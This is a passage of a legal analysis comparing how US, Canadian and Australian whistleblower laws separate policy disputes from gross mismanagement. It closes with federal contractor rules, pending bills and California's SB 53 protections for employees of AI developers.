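Both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses by the time the VA asked the Board to dismiss Hessami's appeal. The Board accepted much of Bennett's testimony as "essentially undisputed". Bennett testified that Nichols always presented research to the hepatitis team, that the team always approved his plans, and that only a few complicated patients stayed on the drugs longer than usual. She also testified that Hessami had never raised patient safety. The Board concluded that Hessami had merely joined a "fairly debatable" argument over policy, and dismissed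 her case without a hearing.

### What an employee must allege to get a hearing

The Federal Circuit sent the case back. Reyna held that at this stage the Board must take the employee's factual allegations as true and ask whether they state a plausible claim. The Board may not prefer the agency's version of the evidence.

The Board's regulation is similar. An allegation is normally sufficient if the employee makes it under oath and it is more than a bare conclusion, plausible on its face, and relevant to the legal issues. At this stage, she has to prove only that she went to the Special Counsel first.

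The food inspector from the earlier example would fail if he swore only that his superior's schedule was gross mismanagement, because that is a conclusion. He would pass if he swore to how many cases the monthly visits had found, how many the new schedule would miss, and what he told her about it. The agency might have three food scientists ready to testify that the plants' own tests will catch the missed cases. The judge must ignore their evidence when deciding whether he gets a hearing, though it may defeat him later.

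Reyna reasoned that Congress gave employees a right to a hearing. In 1984 the Federal Circuit had held that the Board cannot grant summary judgment (a decision based on documents because the facts seem clear), even when the documents clearly favour the agency. If the Board could weigh the agency's testimony while deciding whether it had jurisdiction, any agency could in effect get summary judgment by calling its motion jurisdictional.

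This is particularly important in disputes between experts. Whether Nichols had good clinical reasons depends on what he told the team, what the research showed and how complicated his patients' cases were. Hessami and Bennett gave conflicting accounts of some of these points, and a judge who reads only affidavits cannot see either of them answer questions. Agencies also usually have more experts to call than the employee does. If the Board had been right, an agency could have labelled almost any technical complaint a debatable policy by filing a statement from a qualified person who disagreed.

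The rule still lets judges use common sense, consult public records and read the documents on which the employee's claim depends, so they need not believe everything the employee alleges. So Standley's first appeal would probably have failed even under *Hessami*. Congress gave the duty to the Secretary of Defense in section 1065, and Standley told the Board that senior officers opposed the payload. The judges did not need the department's witnesses for either fact.

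The Board seems to have accepted the point. The next year, another pharmacist, Tao, challenged the dismissal of her whistleblower appeal, and the Board itself told the Federal Circuit that the dismissal should not stand. Fed Circuit Blog (2021) reported that the court sent her case back as well.

### What a guideline can prove

Reyna found that Hessami had adequately alleged three of the five categories. Her allegations of gross waste were based on the gap between the extra cost and any extra benefit, and her allegations of danger on patients taking drugs with known side effects for longer than they needed to. On gross mismanagement, Reyna found that the spending plausibly threatened the center's ability to treat hepatitis C patients because the money was running out. Hessami's belief could be reasonable even if the center later got more money.

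Reyna did not add the non-debatable standard to that last category. The opinion is a published precedent, so it is useful to cite against the loose wording in *Stevens*. It does not overrule *White*, because Hessami complained about one doctor's prescriptions, not an agency policy.

The guidelines were important to all three categories, but they did not help her show a violation of law, the remaining category she might have used. In a footnote, Reyna agreed with the Board that she had given no reason to think departing from treatment guidelines was illegal. A pharmacist who writes only "he broke the guidelines" has therefore not reported the kind of violation that earned Elkassir protection for his email about bulletin boards.

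The guidelines were useful as evidence of error because they let a neutral observer compare Nichols's prescriptions with a standard that neither he nor Hessami had written. Without them, the Board would have had only Hessami's opinion of the right treatment against that of Nichols, who was the doctor. The same observer would also know that the manufacturer's information and the national guidelines allowed longer treatment in some circumstances, so a 16-week prescription could have been proper. Hessami therefore had to allege a departure *without a clinical justification*. Her repeated requests for Nichols's reasons, and Bennett's decision to block the prescriptions, led Reyna to infer that Hessami believed there was none.

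Guidelines can also be wrong or out of date, and an institution may write them partly to save money. The regional recommendation to switch drugs came from a manager of pharmacy benefits, and Bennett testified that there were clinical reasons to prefer the older pair for some patients. If a guideline settled the matter, doctors who used their judgment would have no defense against a colleague who cited it. Under *Hessami*, a guideline only gets the employee a hearing, where the doctor can explain the decision.

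### Comparing the two cases

| | Standley's first appeal (2017) | Hessami (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard relied on | A statute that binds another department and requires no particular device | Guidelines on which drugs to use and for how long |
| Figures | None for the size or likelihood of the harm | Prices per patient, number of new patients, share of the budget spent |
| Who might suffer | The public, if a nuclear explosion went undetected | Patients of one doctor, though she named none who had been harmed |
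| Decision criticised | A funding choice involving several agencies | One doctor's prescriptions |
| Result | Dismissed without a hearing | Dismissal set aside; a hearing if she also adequately alleges causation |

The standard each employee cited probably mattered most. Section 1065, which Standley cited, left officials free to choose how to meet it, so he could have shown a breach only by proving that the country's overall capability had dropped, which had not happened. The guideline Hessami cited covered the choice of drug and the number of weeks of treatment, and an employee can show a departure from that kind of guideline with a prescription record.

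Hessami's figures were about money and directly supported her allegations of waste and mismanagement. She gave no estimate of how many patients would suffer side effects, and Reyna did not ask for one, because the drugs' risks were known and patients were already taking them. The danger Standley described, by contrast, depended on a gap in coverage, then an explosion, then harm from the delay in detecting it. He could perhaps have dated the gap, but nobody could have given him a reliable probability for the explosion. Chambers had faced the same difficulty in warning about the monuments.

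The Board had faulted Hessami because she could not identify a patient whom Nichols had harmed. Reyna disagreed, and contrasted her case with the environmental employee's vague complaint in the Senate's 1978 example. He found it enough that she had identified a particular doctor, particular drugs and a group of people taking them.

The difference between accusing a person and opposing an institution explains only part of the results in Hessami's and Standley's cases. Reyna wrote that debate over hepatitis C policy does not remove protection from reports about "specific prescription decisions", and her institution's stated preference supported Hessami. If the regional network had told doctors to keep using the older drugs, her complaint would have looked much more like White's. But Standley's letter of September 2015 also accused one official of obstructing work that an interagency committee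 had approved, and the judges still called it a policy dispute. The accusation did not help him because he had no rule or known hazard against which to judge the official's conduct.

The two cases are not fully comparable, since the employees alleged different categories of wrongdoing and Standley argued his appeals in court without a lawyer. Hessami also did not win her case in 2020, and Reyna did not find that Nichols had prescribed badly or that the VA had demoted Hessami for complaining. At a hearing, Hessami would be judged by what a neutral observer with her knowledge could conclude. She had attended the hepatitis team's weekly meetings, so if Bennett was telling the truth about what Nichols presented there, she had heard the clinical justification that she said was missing.

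## Gross mismanagement of a federal contract: the rule for private contractors

If a private company had employed Standley to build the same sensors under a contract with the Department of Energy, the WPA would not have covered him, but two other statutes might have. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects people who work on federal contracts and grants generally, and section 4701 of Title 10 protects those who work on contracts and grants from the Department of Defense and NASA. Both statutes use the phrase "gross mismanagement," so it applies to disclosures by private employees too.

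Section 4712 forbids an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of "gross mismanagement of a Federal contract or grant". Because the mismanagement must be of a contract or grant, a report that executives are ruining the company does not count as a disclosure of gross mismanagement under this section unless the trouble affects the work the government is paying for.

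Most of the other categories have similar limits. The waste must be of federal funds, and an abuse of authority or a violation of law must relate to a federal contract or grant. The exception is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which Congress listed without mentioning contracts.

Both statutes cover employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors. A researcher in a university laboratory funded by federal grants can therefore use section 4712, and so can a programmer at a small firm that supplies one component to a larger contractor.

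### Whom the employee must tell

The WPA protects disclosures to almost anyone, including newspapers. The contractor statutes protect only disclosures to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract (or, under section 4712, the grant);
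- an authorised official of the Department of Justice or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

Under this list, Chambers's interview with the Washington Post would not have been protected, but her email to Weatherly, who worked for a House subcommittee, probably would have been. Within a company, a disclosure to a compliance officer clearly qualifies, but one to an ordinary supervisor may not. It is also unclear whether a complaint made only to the person accused qualifies. Congress settled that last question for federal employees in the 2012 Act but did not add the same wording to the contractor rule.

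### From the inspector general to a jury

An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency involved. The inspector general must investigate and report within 180 days, or up to 360 if the employee agrees, unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a prohibited reprisal or repeats an earlier case. The head of the agency then has 30 days to deny relief or act against the company, such as by ordering it to reinstate the employee with back pay.

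If the agency head denies relief, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company in a federal district court, where either side may ask for a jury. The burdens of proof are the same as for federal employees, so the company must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. The Fifth Circuit (2026) described such evidence as leaving the judge or jury with an abiding conviction that the company's account is highly probable.

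Agencies miss the official deadlines. In a case about records management at a nuclear waste site, the Department of Energy's *Decision and Order* (2026) came ten weeks after the inspector general's report. HCAMag's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* describes how a worker named Ikome agreed to a 180-day extension, still got no report, and then failed to get a court to order one. The right to sue without waiting for the agency is therefore valuable.

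It also keeps these cases out of the Federal Circuit, because appeals from district courts go to the regional appeals courts, which do not have to follow *White*.

### Fuerst: White's standard without a policy clause

The leading decision is the Eleventh Circuit's *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022). Fuerst was the housing authority's senior real estate lawyer. The authority got most of its money from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and it had a 2011 agreement with a developer called Integral to rebuild a former housing project. The authority's new chief executive, Catherine Buell, thought the terms were poor and wanted to withhold approval of an upcoming financial closing until Integral accepted better ones.

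Fuerst told the authority's investment committee on February 16, 2017, that this was dangerous. If the closing came too late, the parties would miss deadlines for tax credits that paid for the building. The authority could then default on a $30 million HUD grant, which required financing to close by March 28. The authority fired her on March 10, citing a loss of confidence in her legal advice.

HUD's inspector general told Fuerst that section 4712 did not cover her, and a district judge agreed, reasoning that it protected only employees of contractors. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reading because the statute plainly names grantees. But it dismissed her case because the allegations in her own complaint showed that she had no reasonable belief that gross mismanagement had occurred.

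To define the phrase, the judges read section 4712 together with the WPA because its list of protected disclosures closely follows the WPA's. They adopted the disinterested observer test from *Lachance* and the non-debatable standard from *White*. Neither contractor statute contains a policy clause, and the judges did not mention the one in the 2012 Act. They still excluded "run-of-the-mill policy disputes", relying on the word "gross", which they defined as glaring or flagrant, using a dictionary.

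The absence of the clause therefore made no difference in Fuerst's case, which fits the view that the clause restates existing law. Its absence still protects contractor employees from the risk that a judge will use the clause to screen out a complaint before looking at the facts.

The court borrowed selectively. If the two statutes should be read together, the Senate report on the 2012 Act, which criticized *White*, is also relevant, as is the Board's own definition, under which a substantial risk to the mission is enough. The court discussed neither. *White* also concerned officials choosing public policy, whereas a contractor has promised the government particular work for a particular price. Its managers have less room to defend poor work as a policy choice, and the contract often provides a written standard for judging them, much as the treatment guidelines did in Hessami's case.

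### "Before the foul"

Fuerst lost mainly because she spoke too early. The court concluded that section 4712 "does not permit an employee to blow the whistle before the foul". At that point, Buell's plan still needed the committee's approval, and nobody knew whether Integral would walk away, give in or change its mind later. Fuerst had also conceded that there was "no harm in seeking to renegotiate a deal".

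This is stricter than the rule in *White*. White also spoke before the Air Force put its standards into force, but the Federal Circuit did not hold his timing against him. He lost because the standards were debatable. Taken literally, the Eleventh Circuit's phrase would exclude every warning about a decision that managers have not yet made, which is when a warning is easiest to act on. If Fuerst had waited for the committee to vote, she would have had a better claim, but the authority would have been closer to losing its grant.

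The decision can also be read more narrowly. Fuerst's prediction depended on the committee agreeing, then Integral refusing, then the parties missing the deadline. Herman's warning about the prison hospital had failed for a similar reason. The court did not have to consider a plan that was certain to breach a grant on the day managers adopted it, which would be a different case.

The court was less careful with her claim that she had reported a violation of law. It had said that an employee need not prove that a violation occurred, but then rejected her claim because she offered no evidence that the authority "violated any law, rule, or regulation". She was warning of a future default, so the better ground would again have been that she could not reasonably expect one yet.

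In a footnote that helps employees, the judges told district courts not to treat colleagues' disagreement as proof that a whistleblower was unreasonable, because the colleagues may be protecting their own jobs. A company therefore cannot establish that a decision was "debatable" just by collecting statements from its staff.

### How close to the contract?

Fuerst complained about a deal with a private developer, which the housing authority said was not a federal contract. The Eleventh Circuit did not reject her claim on that ground. The authority could have lost its HUD grant if the deal had not closed on time, and a private deal can matter if the employee can explain its connection to a federal grant.

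The connection is easiest to see when someone misleads the government about the work itself. In *Casias v. Raytheon*, an employee said his supervisor had told him to change data on a GPS project for the Air Force so that it looked more successful. He said he made the change and then immediately reported the instruction to the company's leadership. According to Proskauer's *Tenth Circuit Affirms $1 Million Jury Award to Whistleblower*, Raytheon later moved him from a job managing dozens of people to one managing two. The appeals court upheld a jury's award to him in July 2022.

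*Retaliation Claim Under Law Protecting Defense Contractor Whistleblowers Cannot Go Forward* (Deschenaux, 2023) describes a linguist who alleged that a defence contractor had fired her after she complained of being shoved. An appeals court ruled against her. Such a complaint may be entirely justified, but it has little to do with whether the government is getting the language services it paid for.

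Many workplace complaints are neither clearly trivial nor clearly gross mismanagement. Equipment that a contractor leaves unused, for example, might be a trivial expense or a sign that nobody is managing the contract, so an employee who reports it should explain what the government is losing.

### The 2026 contractor bill

Congress is close to widening both statutes. In May, the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, without objection (Congressional Record, *Senate Floor*, 2026). The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that Congress still had to reconcile the two bills, and that the House version left out intelligence agency contractors.

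The July text, the House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), would make four main changes:

- It would protect former employees who spoke up before they left, and contractors and grantees themselves as well as their staff.
- It would protect anyone who refuses an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant.
- It would close a gap for reprisals that the government requests. At present a company may punish an employee if a federal official with the authority to do so gives it a directive that leaves no choice. Under the bill no official would have that authority.
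- It would stop companies from using an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep a claim out of court.

The bill would not define gross mismanagement or add a policy clause, so *Fuerst* would remain as strong a precedent as it is now. An employee who objects to a debatable decision would have more ways to sue but would be no more likely to win.

The House took up an amended S. 4631 on November 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that the bill won a voice vote, but that Representative Glenn Grothman then postponed the decision by objecting that too few members were present. Grothman had moved the bill himself, so his objection looks like the usual way of obtaining a recorded vote, not an attempt to stop the bill. As of December 1 the House had not held that vote. The Senate would also have to accept the House's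 amendments before the bill could go to the President.

Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, reported that the President issued an order in November on how contractors handle requests from Congress. Agencies are to consider ending the contracts of companies that fail to notify the White House of these requests or fail to withhold what it tells them to. The order cannot repeal an employee's statutory right to speak to a committee, but a company that fears losing its contracts may be quicker to punish an employee who exercises it.

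### AI developers and their agreements

Several leading AI developers have sold their models to the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The following month the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, added models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main purchasing schedule. Agencies can cancel or replace these agreements, so an employee would have to find out which were in force when she made her disclosure.

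She would also have to find out what kind of agreement it was. The department described OpenAI's award as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that agencies use to buy prototypes. Vadiee and Garland (2018), in *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction" Authority*, explain that these are not procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or grants. A company could therefore argue that its employee has not reported on a "contract or grant". She could reply that section 4701 covers any "contract" awarded by the head of an agency and does not use the word "procurement". She could add that Vadiee and Garland call these agreements enforceable. Her argument seems the better one, but a court might not accept it.

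Both statutes exclude disclosures by employees of intelligence agencies' contractors about intelligence activities or anything they discovered while providing the services. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, a House of Representatives guide for employees, notes that separate laws apply to work for intelligence agencies.

### A model for the food agency, and a chatbot for everyone else

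Suppose the food agency from the earlier example signs an ordinary contract with an AI company for a model that reads laboratory reports and picks out plants needing an urgent visit. The contract requires the model to catch at least 95 of every 100 dangerous results. An engineer tests an update and finds that it catches 60. Her manager delivers it anyway and gives the agency the score from before the update. She reports this to the official who oversees the contract, and the company fires her.

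Section 4712 should protect her. She told someone on the list, and her report concerned the work the agency had bought. No reasonable person could think that 60 satisfies a requirement of 95, so she meets even the standard in *White*. The company has already delivered the update, so it cannot argue that her report was premature. The false score may also be a violation of law related to the contract, which would give her a second, easier claim.

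Her position is weaker if the facts are less clear. Suppose the contract sets no figure, and the update catches 88 dangerous results instead of 92 but returns its answers in an hour instead of a day. Some food scientists would accept that trade-off, so under *Fuerst* her complaint is probably only a disagreement about how to do the job. If the manager had only proposed the update at a meeting, the company would also quote the line about the foul.

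Now suppose the same company is about to release a chatbot to the public. The engineer objects that managers have cut safety testing from eight weeks to two to beat a competitor, and she tells the same official. However reckless the decision, she has not disclosed gross mismanagement of a federal contract, because the agency is not buying the chatbot. Arguing that a scandal might ruin the company and so interrupt its work for the agency would not help, because that argument depends on even more guesses than Fuerst's warning did. If both products run on the same model, however, a flaw in the chatbot may also affect the agency's version, and she should explain how in her disclosure.

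She might still rely on the danger category if she had specific evidence, such as tests in which the chatbot told people with nut allergies that certain foods were safe. Section 4701 lists danger in a separate paragraph that doesn't mention contracts, and the House bill would do the same in section 4712. Read literally, both statutes protect an employee who reports a danger from any of the contractor's products. The company would answer that Congress was protecting federal spending. It would also argue that a complaint must go to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", and that no agency is involved in a consumer chatbot. If a court agreed with the company, she would need a statute that covers private AI work directly.

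## How Canada and Australia separate policy disputes from wrongdoing

American judges now apply the non-debatable standard to federal contractors as well as federal agencies. Canada and Australia each wrote a different test for policy complaints into their whistleblower statutes. The Canadian test depends on how the government reached a decision, and the Australian test depends on what the complaint is about. Both statutes cover the public sector, so neither would protect an engineer at a private AI company who objected to the company's own product.

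### Canada: seven factors and no definition

The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner investigates wrongdoing in Canada's federal government under the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act. The Act's list of wrongdoing, reproduced in the Commissioner's *Case Reports*, is similar to the American one. It includes breaking a law, misusing public funds, "gross mismanagement in the public sector" and creating a substantial and specific danger to people or the environment.

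Parliament did not define gross mismanagement, and the courts have said only that its meaning depends on the organisation. The commissioner's guidance, *Gross mismanagement*, lists seven factors. One is "serious errors that are not debatable among reasonable people", the phrase from *White*. Another is a substantial risk of significant harm to an organisation's ability to carry out its mandate, which is nearly the Board's definition. The others include whether the wrongdoing was deliberate or systemic and whether it threatens public confidence.

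Canada also uses the American test, but only as one factor among several. A Canadian employee could therefore in principle show gross mismanagement even if a few sensible people defended the decision.

That has not happened often, if at all. Of the 22 case reports that the commissioner had sent to Parliament by December 2025, 12 found gross mismanagement. Eight of these 12 concerned managers who mistreated staff or failed to deal with others who did. In another, the prison service let chemically treated water leak into the soil at its Matsqui site for nearly four years. None of the summaries describes a contested programme like the Air Force's college standards.

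### A balanced and informed process

Section 24 of Canada's *Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act* (2005) allows, but does not require, the commissioner to refuse to deal with a disclosure, or to stop investigating it, if it concerns the outcome of a "balanced and informed decision-making process" on a public policy issue. The section's wording was still current in May 2026.

In ordinary English, a process is balanced if the people in charge listened to more than one side, and informed if they had the important facts. The French version, which has equal authority, omits the words about public policy. Under the French wording, the commissioner could turn away a complaint about almost any decision that managers had made with care.

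Yacine Agnaou, a federal prosecutor in Quebec, wanted to charge a multinational company in a tax case. His managers thought it was too early, partly because the tax agency was still dealing with the company's objection to its reassessment. He argued for charges at several meetings in February 2009. A committee of senior lawyers then met without him and advised against them. On April 1, the chief prosecutor heard Agnaou again and confirmed the decision not to charge. In 2011, Agnaou alleged gross mismanagement in a 36-page brief to the commissioner's office, with 86 appendices. The deputy commissioner declined to investigate.

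In *Agnaou v. Attorney General of Canada* (2014), Judge Annis of the Federal Court upheld the commissioner's refusal. Agnaou's superiors had more experience than he did, they had consulted his colleagues, and he had had many chances to give his opinion. Annis added that even if he accepted the alleged "gross misconduct" as true, the procedure had been balanced and informed. In *Agnaou v. Attorney General of Canada* (2015), the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the dispute was an honest difference of opinion. It also gave the commissioner more freedom than Annis did, holding that he may turn away disclosures even when it is not plain and obvious that he should.

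The managers clearly listened to Agnaou. But he also alleged that they had decided to close the file before he finished his report, after a third party interfered, and had then used an unusual procedure to make the decision look legitimate. If so, the meetings prove very little, since managers can hold meetings about a decision they have already made. Nobody investigated these allegations. It is also odd to call the decision whether to charge one company "a public policy issue", and the case fits the French wording better than the English.

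### Scientists who wanted more safety data

Shiv Chopra and Margaret Haydon evaluated veterinary drugs for Health Canada, the federal health department. In 2002 they complained that the department was approving drugs for food-producing animals without the data needed to show that people could safely eat the meat. They also alleged that supervisors pressed evaluators to approve drugs and that those who resisted faced discipline.

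An investigator reported in 2008 that the department had either obtained the required data or not approved the drugs. The following year Commissioner Christiane Ouimet closed the case without a finding on wrongdoing. She considered all three allegations "rooted in differences in scientific opinion", according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Chopra and Haydon v. Attorney General of Canada* (2014). Regulations let the health minister decide how much evidence to require, and she did not think Parliament wanted her office to judge how well he used that discretion.

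Her caution is understandable, because she had no laboratory and 12 other scientists in the same directorate had written that they never felt undue pressure. But section 24 concerns the process, and she said little about it. In *Chopra and Haydon v. Attorney General of Canada* (Federal Court, 2013), the two scientists argued that she had not identified any formal process that dealt with their concerns. They said the only justification for skipping the human safety review of one product was a two-sentence email stating that the small amount of antibiotic posed no additional risk and that no review was needed.

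The email may have been right, but an email alone is hardly a balanced and informed process. Annis could at least point to the meetings Agnaou had attended, whereas Ouimet inferred that the matter was one of policy because there was a scientific debate and a minister had discretion. The Board took much the same shortcut with Hessami, the hospital pharmacist.

The case is weaker authority than it looks because the scientists did not challenge Ouimet's decision in time. The judges therefore considered only whether a later commissioner's refusal to reopen the file was reasonable. They held that it was, and the Supreme Court of Canada denied permission for a further appeal in *Chopra and Haydon v. Attorney General of Canada* (2015).

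### Protection without an investigation

In the United States, an employee whose complaint is only a policy disagreement loses protection from retaliation. Section 24 instead determines whether the commissioner has to look into the complaint.

Agnaou's second case depended on this difference. He had a priority right to a post at a certain level and alleged that the prosecution service had reclassified two such posts to avoid appointing him. He said the service confirmed the plan on the first working day after the deputy commissioner refused to investigate his disclosure. The deputy commissioner rejected this complaint too, and Annis agreed, partly because there had been no wrongdoing.

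Judge Gauthier reversed that ruling in another decision issued the same day, also called *Agnaou v. Attorney General of Canada* (2015). She held that an employee who believes in good faith that he is reporting wrongdoing must be able to do so without fear of reprisals, even if the commissioner later decides that what he reported was not gross mismanagement. Agnaou had emailed his objections to a supervisor in April 2009 and did not need to mention the Act or use its vocabulary. The commissioner may reject a reprisal complaint at the outset only when it plainly falls outside the law. Gauthier declared Agnaou's complaint admissible, though he still had to prove that the service had punished him for the emails.

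The Canadian standard is more generous than the disinterested observer test, under which a sincere belief is not enough. The Canadian Act also covers wrongdoing that is "about to be committed", so a court could not easily apply the American reasoning about blowing the whistle "before the foul". But the Act's usual routes for disclosure are narrower than the WPA's, since an employee normally has to tell a supervisor, a designated senior officer or the commissioner.

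### Australia: complaints that are only about policy

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects officials who report "disclosable conduct", which includes illegality, maladministration, waste of public money and unreasonable danger to health or safety. Section 31, headed "Disagreements with government policies etc.", excludes conduct that relates *only* to a government policy, a minister's action or the related spending priorities that a person disagrees with (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023).

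Suppose a minister adopts the food inspection cut as government policy. An inspector who writes that two visits a year are too few is complaining only about the policy, so section 31 excludes his complaint. If he reports that a manager falsified contamination records to make the cut look harmless, his complaint relates to the policy but not only to it, so section 31 does not exclude it. Without the word "only", the government could treat a report of fraud as a policy disagreement whenever the fraud took place in a government programme.

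The law is less clear when the policy itself does the damage, as in *Chambers*. The American policy clause has an exception that protects anyone who reasonably believes the policy creates a substantial and specific danger. Section 31 has no such exception, so the answer depends on what "only" means. If a danger to the public is a separate matter from the policy that causes it, and any predicted harm counts as a danger, the exclusion would cover very little. If the danger is simply one of the policy's effects, the most serious warnings about government policy would have no protection. The sensible compromise is to protect the inspector if he identifies a particular, unreasonable danger, but not if he merely predicts that the policy will work badly.

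Parliament kept section 31 when it amended the Act in 2023. The main change to what officials can report was a new section 29A on "personal work-related conduct" (compare the earlier version, Federal Register of Legislation, 2018). It excludes most individual workplace grievances, such as disputes about promotion or bullying, unless they involve reprisals or are serious enough to undermine public confidence in an agency. Some of the mistreatment that Canada's commissioner has called gross mismanagement might therefore not qualify in Australia.

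### White's complaint in three countries

White lost in the United States because reasonable people disagreed about the college standards. The Air Force had written the standards in a hurry, but that did not affect the result.

In Canada, the short notice and the lack of a cost-benefit analysis would matter because they suggest that the process was not well informed. But experts had helped to write the standards, and White had a chance to object. After *Agnaou*, a commissioner could probably refuse to investigate and have a court uphold the refusal.

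White might still have been protected. If he told his supervisor and honestly believed he was describing gross mismanagement, the commissioner could not have rejected his reprisal complaint just because the standards were debatable. He would then have had a good case on causation, because his views were the reason for the move.

An Australian decision would depend on whose policy the standards were, rather than on their quality. If they counted as government policy, section 31 would exclude his complaint, because he alleged only that they were bad. But Air Force officials had written them, and he could argue that an agency's rules for its contractors are not the government's policy. If that argument succeeded, he would have to show only maladministration, which can include unreasonable conduct and does not have to be "gross". He might therefore do better in Australia than in either of the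 other countries.

### What each test misses

The food inspector's case shows how the tests differ. In each row of this table, the minister has adopted the cut as government policy.

| How the cut came about | United States: is the error debatable? | Canada: how did officials decide? | Australia: what is the complaint about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials spend six months consulting scientists, who split evenly, and choose badly | Debatable, so not gross mismanagement | The commissioner may decline | Only policy, so excluded |
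| An official decides in an afternoon and consults nobody, but many scientists would have agreed | Debatable, so not gross mismanagement | Section 24's policy ground does not fit | Only policy, so excluded |
| Officials consult widely but hide the contamination figures from the scientists | The cut may be debatable, but he may be able to report the concealment separately | Not an informed process | Not only policy, so he can report the concealment |

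The Canadian test has a practical advantage in disputes between experts, because an outsider who cannot judge a drug or a satellite sensor can usually find out who attended the meetings, what they read and whether anyone answered the objections. The test also gives managers a reason to consult people before acting.

The test's weakness is that a careful process can still produce a bad decision. The officials in the first row may do more harm than the one in the second, yet the commissioner can refuse the complaint about them. The official who decided in an afternoon may have been right, but she has no process to point to. The commissioner would still have to find gross mismanagement in her case, and a hasty decision that does no damage is unlikely to qualify. An agency that knows the test can also hold meetings just to create a record. The commissioner can detect that only by investigating,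 and section 24 allows a refusal before any investigation starts.

The Australian test is the easiest to apply, since an official can often classify a complaint by reading it. It also leaves ministers to answer for their policies to Parliament and voters instead of to an investigator. But section 31 can exclude a complaint about a minister's reckless choice without anyone assessing how reckless it was. The section also gives agencies a reason to describe their own decisions as government policy.

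Of the three countries, only the United States directly tests whether the policy was indefensible. In theory, an American employee can win no matter how many meetings the agency held or how senior the person who approved the policy was. In practice, as White's case showed, American agencies also benefit from consulting experts first, though the test does not require it.

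## What AI whistleblower laws and bills protect

Engineers at private AI companies cannot use the WPA, and the contractor statutes help them mainly when their reports concern work the government is paying for. Lawmakers have therefore begun to write whistleblower protections for the AI industry. Neither California's SB 53, which is in force, nor the main federal bill mentions gross mismanagement or contains a policy clause. Both protect reports of illegality and serious danger, but they define the danger differently.

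| Measure | Illegality | Danger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Breaches of the state's frontier AI law | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Violations of federal law connected with AI | A failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger | Introduced May 2025, not enacted |
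| Grassley–Coons amendment to the defence bill | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Filed June 2026; the defence bill was still pending in mid-November |
| Great American AI Act | Based on leading state laws | Based on leading state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

### California: more than 50 people in one incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from punishing a covered employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the state's new frontier AI law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

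A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
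- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious harms. A chatbot that tells people with nut allergies that unsafe foods are safe might kill hundreds of them, but the deaths would happen one at a time and in none of the three ways. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), gives the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives. LawAI was criticising an earlier draft of SB 53, but the final list also leaves out conventional explosives.

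Because a risk can be foreseeable and material without being likely, the definition suits rare disasters, which the federal danger test handles badly. But the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger". A California judge who borrowed the factors from *Chambers* would ask how likely the disaster was and how soon it might happen.

SB 53 also covers few people. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills someone. An engineer who works on making the model faster and notices a danger does not qualify. Congress took nearly the opposite approach in the 2012 Act, which requires extra proof from federal employees whose main job is to find wrongdoing.

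A covered employee may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct it, but not to a newspaper. If she sues, the burdens of proof are much like those in the WPA. The attorney general's first annual report on these disclosures is due in 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law.

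### When company policy becomes law

In a dispute over a safety tradeoff, the protection for reporting illegality may be more useful than the one for reporting danger. SB 53 requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Managers who ignore the framework may therefore be breaking state law, and the company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

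Suppose a framework promises eight weeks of safety testing before each release, and managers release a model after two. An engineer can report this as a violation without showing that two weeks was indefensible, or even that the model is dangerous. The food inspector could do the same if a regulation required monthly visits. Employees outside the safety staff can also report the violation, because SB 53 preserves section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, a general law that protects California employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within the company.

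How much this helps her depends on what the company wrote. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, she is again disputing a judgment call. The company can also amend its framework, so managers could describe the shorter testing period as an amendment, though the company would have to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days.

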